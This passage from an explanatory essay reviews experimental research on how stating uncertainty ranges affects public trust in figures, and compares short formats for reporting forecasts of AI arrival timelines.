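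Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished uncertain advice from advisers who lack confidence. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or said that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, most preferred the one who included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that people disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

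Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people act on advice that includes a confidence interval. In all but one of their studies, participants were more likely to replace their own forecast with the adviser's when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. This suggests that a range may make a forecast more persuasive, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that ranges do little harm.

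The largest set of experiments on trust comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total. Some people read a bare figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others read the same figure with a numerical range, or with a sentence explaining that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The combined effects below are in standard deviations:

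| Added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If we picked one person who had seen the range and one who had seen only the number, the first would trust the number less about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With the sentence about uncertainty in place of the range, this rises to 65%. Some loss of trust is also reasonable, since readers learn from the range that the number is less exact than they may have thought.

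In a field experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers read a real article about unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly more uncertain than those who saw only "3.9%", but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

These experiments concern facts about the past and present, and people might react differently to forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly change trust in the source. Adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

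In an experiment with 2,309 people in Britain, Kerr and colleagues compared estimates of current deaths with projections for the coming week. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust in either case, even though the projected range was very wide, from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day. But they cite another pandemic experiment in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw one number.

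A week is also much shorter than the decades in an AI forecast, and nobody's reputation would have suffered if the week had passed uneventfully. But Van der Bles and colleagues did test a range as wide, in proportion, as the running example's 1.7 to 21.6 years. They told some participants that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of each range is almost 13 times the bottom, and trust in the number did not fall significantly. So the fear of losing trust is a weak reason for leaving out a range.

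Readers may not take in how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, participants did not find the figure significantly more or less certain. They noticed the range, but probably had no sense of what a wide one would look like. This is a problem for AI timelines, where the width is often the main message. Ord's phrasing for a policymaker, that AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, may work better than a pair of dates because it gives the width in familiar units.

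Vague words are the worst way to express uncertainty. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure had no detectable effect on how uncertain participants thought it was, so "around 2030" may be little better than "2030". Explicitly stating uncertainty without giving numbers does make people see the figure as more uncertain, but it reduces trust the most. A forecaster who says only "we don't know" is being honest, but people would probably believe her more if she added her 10% and 90% dates.

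Some forecasters want a large audience as well as trust. Messages about science that sound uncertain tend to spread less on social media, so a forecast that gives a single date may reach more people than one that gives a range. That gives those forecasters a reason to leave out the range, regardless of how it would affect readers.

### Formats for a short report

A news item or a briefing has room for perhaps one sentence about a forecast. Three formats fit, and each loses something different:

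| Format | In the running example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Two quantiles | 10% chance within 1.7 years, 90% within 21.6 | the centre of the distribution |
| Median with an 80% interval | 6 years, probably between 1.7 and 21.6 | how far the tails extend, and any chance of "never" |
| Probability by a fixed date | 43% chance within 5 years | almost everything before and after that date |

Adamczewski prefers two quantiles for surveys because they give headline writers no single year to pick out. But readers who want a central date will make one up. If they take the midpoint between 1.7 and 21.6, they get 11.6 years, by which time the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the event will have happened. Giving a range without a central figure may also reduce trust. In an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, doing so lowered trust in the number by about a third of a standard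 deviation, while giving the same range with a central figure had no significant effect.

The median with an 80% interval avoids both problems. It also shows the skew, because 6 is much closer to 1.7 than to 21.6. Its main weakness is that people will repeat "6 years" more often than the interval. The word "probably" is too vague to replace "80%", because people interpret such words very differently. If the forecaster thinks the event may never happen, she has to state that probability separately.

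A probability by a fixed date suits readers with a deadline. A student deciding on the five-year course mainly needs to know the 43% chance that the event comes first. Anyone can score the forecast once the date passes, and the date doesn't move later just because time has gone by. But the forecast gives little information about the rest of the distribution. A forecaster with a median of 7.2 years and a log standard deviation of 2 would also give a 43% chance within 5 years, but a 30% chance that the wait exceeds 20 years, compared with 11% in the running example. Adding a probability for a second date, such as 89% within 20 years, would distinguish the two forecasts.
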